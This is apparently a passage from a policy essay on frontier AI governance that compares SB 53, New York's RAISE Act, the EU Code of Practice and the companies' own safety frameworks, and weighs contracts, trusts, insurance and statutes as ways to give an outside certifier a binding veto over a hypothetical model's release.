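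OpenAI has found gaps in its own approach. Before the attack on Hugging Face, it concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, and did not cover every run in which models used tools. In August, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". A compliance review in June might have found every required procedure in place and still missed the gap in monitoring.

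### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The developer must describe how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and manages risks from internal use. The law doesn't set the thresholds or give the assessors a vote on release. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

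The state can therefore punish a developer for breaking a promise, but the developer largely decides what to promise. Suppose one developer promises safeguards that block 99 per cent of dangerous requests and achieves 97 per cent, while another promises 80 per cent and achieves 85. Only the first has broken its framework, although it has the safer model, so both have a legal incentive to promise less.

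The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers could not have rewritten that standard, though regulators and courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Later amendments dropped the ban, and the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 largely follows California's law.

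Illinois's SB 315 requires audits that will make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework without being noticed, but a developer with a weak framework can still pass. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed inspectors would judge the frameworks themselves, though developers could reject most of the inspectors' advice.

The framework a state enforces may also differ from the one that guides the company's decisions. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate document because it wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as evidence that Anthropic is willing to submit one document for the law and another "for real".

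OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers SB 53, separate from its Preparedness Framework. Keeping them separate makes practical sense because the law's definitions differ from the companies' own. But a company could break its voluntary policy without breaking the framework that the state can enforce.

OpenAI also decides for itself whether its legal framework is adequate. It assesses the framework at least once a year, and its legal department oversees any updates. Material changes go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, but no outsider has to agree to them.

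### Who accepts the risk under the EU Code

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code's requirements into a model document for a hypothetical developer, though METR cautions that the draft may not comply fully. Under the draft, the developer defines levels of risk, tests its model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards and reassess the risk before proceeding. The draft says independent assessments "may inform decisions".

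The Code requires a developer to stop when the developer itself finds the risk unacceptable, but does not let an evaluator make that finding for it. Under METR's draft, evaluators receive access to the most capable versions of a released model, including one with minimal safeguards. The developer need not provide this access if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model. A developer that applied this category too generously would lose a useful check on its own judgment.

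OpenAI follows much the same division. It documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail, with advice from external experts "as available and appropriate". If it later has reasonable grounds to think something has seriously undermined the justification, it reassesses the model and updates its report as appropriate.

Suppose an evaluator told Tern's developer that Tern was too dangerous for release in Europe. The developer could release it anyway, but would have to defend its reasoning in a report to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission could then restrict the model. An evaluator's objection is therefore more useful in Europe than under a purely voluntary policy, but the Commission would probably act only after release.

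### When a rival is less careful

Both Anthropic and OpenAI allow for a competitor taking fewer precautions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause itself adds conditions, starting with the requirement that OpenAI "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. To lower its required safeguards, OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI promises to share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

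Anthropic's Appendix A starts from the opposite direction and lists situations in which it promises to do more.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
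| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. A model that could help design a biological weapon but could do neither of these things would not trigger either promise to delay, although Anthropic has separate plans for biological safeguards. The second promise also lapses if a single relevant competitor is careless. Anthropic may still pause in other situations, but it doesn't promise to.

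The companies' reason is that one developer's restraint may not lower total risk. Suppose a rival's model answers 20 of every 100 dangerous requests, while Tern answers 1. If the two models are equally capable, a criminal who can use either will choose the rival's, so delaying Tern would protect few people. Meanwhile, Tern's developer would lose money it could have spent on safety research, and some influence over the industry's standards.

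This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it is less convincing when every developer uses it. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and each new model adds one percentage point. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet ten releases double the risk. The rival might also withdraw its model. If Tern's developer had by then weakened its safeguards to let through 10 requests in 100, Tern would be ten times as helpful to criminals as before. OpenAI's clause would require the developer to tighten its safeguards if the rival improved its own, but does not cover a withdrawal.

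Anthropic requires itself to explain any such argument in its Risk Report. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on competitors' behaviour, it must compare its models with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, assess the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. Readers can then challenge the reasoning. But Anthropic still judges how careful its competitors are, and admits it will often lack the information to be sure.

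### A fixed standard against a moving one

A certifier with a fixed standard would sometimes have to refuse what these clauses permit. Suppose Tern's developer has adopted Anthropic's first promise. In January it has a clear lead and can't show that Tern is safe enough, so it delays. In March a rival catches up and the promise lapses, although Tern is as dangerous as before. The certifier would refuse Tern in both months.

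The developer could object that its customers will now buy from a rival and that nobody will be safer. This objection is strong if the certifier's authority covers only one company, but much weaker if a statute requires every developer to have a certificate, because the certifier can then refuse the rival's model too. Foreign developers and models with published weights would remain a problem.

If the certifier instead took competitors' models into account, the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. It would be better for the public authority responsible for the standard to change it openly for all developers, after hearing evidence about the competitor. A legislature that preferred to keep a competitor clause could at least require an outsider to confirm that the competitor's safeguards were weaker. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their standards of evidence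 to avoid a race to the bottom.

### Ways to make a refusal binding

A developer could accept an outside veto before any legislature imposes one. The ways to do this differ in what happens if the developer ignores a refusal and in who can remove the restriction.

| Method | If the developer releases anyway | Who can amend or waive it | Does it reach internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A court may stop the release or award damages | The parties can amend it; the party that received the promise can waive it | If the contract includes it and outsiders can check |
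| Outside director | Nothing, if the other directors have outvoted the outsider | The board or shareholders, depending on the company's rules | Yes, where the board makes the decision |
| Trust with consent rights | The executives have exceeded their authority | The trust can consent; whoever controls the underlying document can change it | If the consent right includes it |
| Condition of insurance or purchase | The developer loses the insurance or the customer | The insurer or buyer | Insurance can; a purchase condition usually doesn't |
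| Statute | Fines, court orders or other penalties in the law | The legislature can amend it; officials can waive it only where the law allows exemptions | If the law includes it |

A contract is strongest when the party that can enforce it wants to do so. A certifier that depends on the developer's fees is a poor choice to enforce it. A rival would be more willing, but competition law may prevent companies from agreeing to delay their products. Amodei has acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

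An outside director can question executives and see confidential documents but has only one vote, whereas a consent right can give an outsider a veto. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has such a right over some Risk Reports, but the board could remove it by amending the Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires consulting the Trust but not getting its consent. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that outsiders ultimately have to trust Anthropic because it can change the policy at any time. Writing the consent right into the company's charter would make it harder to remove, because a change would usually need shareholders' approval as well as the board's.

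Insurers and customers can make it more expensive to ignore a refusal, but they can seldom prevent a release. Tern's developer could go without insurance unless a law required it, or sell to less demanding customers. Competition could also lead an insurer to drop its certification requirement at renewal. However, an insurer that covered losses from internal use might require a certificate before the developer let Tern write code, a stage that most customers never see.

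A statute can bind developers that would never volunteer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, his proposed legislation would require risk assessments before training or internal deployment and let the government block unsafe models. A law that covered only public release would still let Tern's developer use a refused model to build the next one.

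Until such a law exists, the strongest option is probably a charter clause that forbids both release and extensive internal use without a certificate, unless an independent trust consents to an exception. The trust could override a mistaken refusal without leaving the decision to executives who profit from the release. It would need its own technical advisers to judge the dispute, and its members would need protection from dismissal by the board. But the clause would bind only one developer, whose shareholders would have a reason to repeal it as soon as a less careful rival began taking customers.
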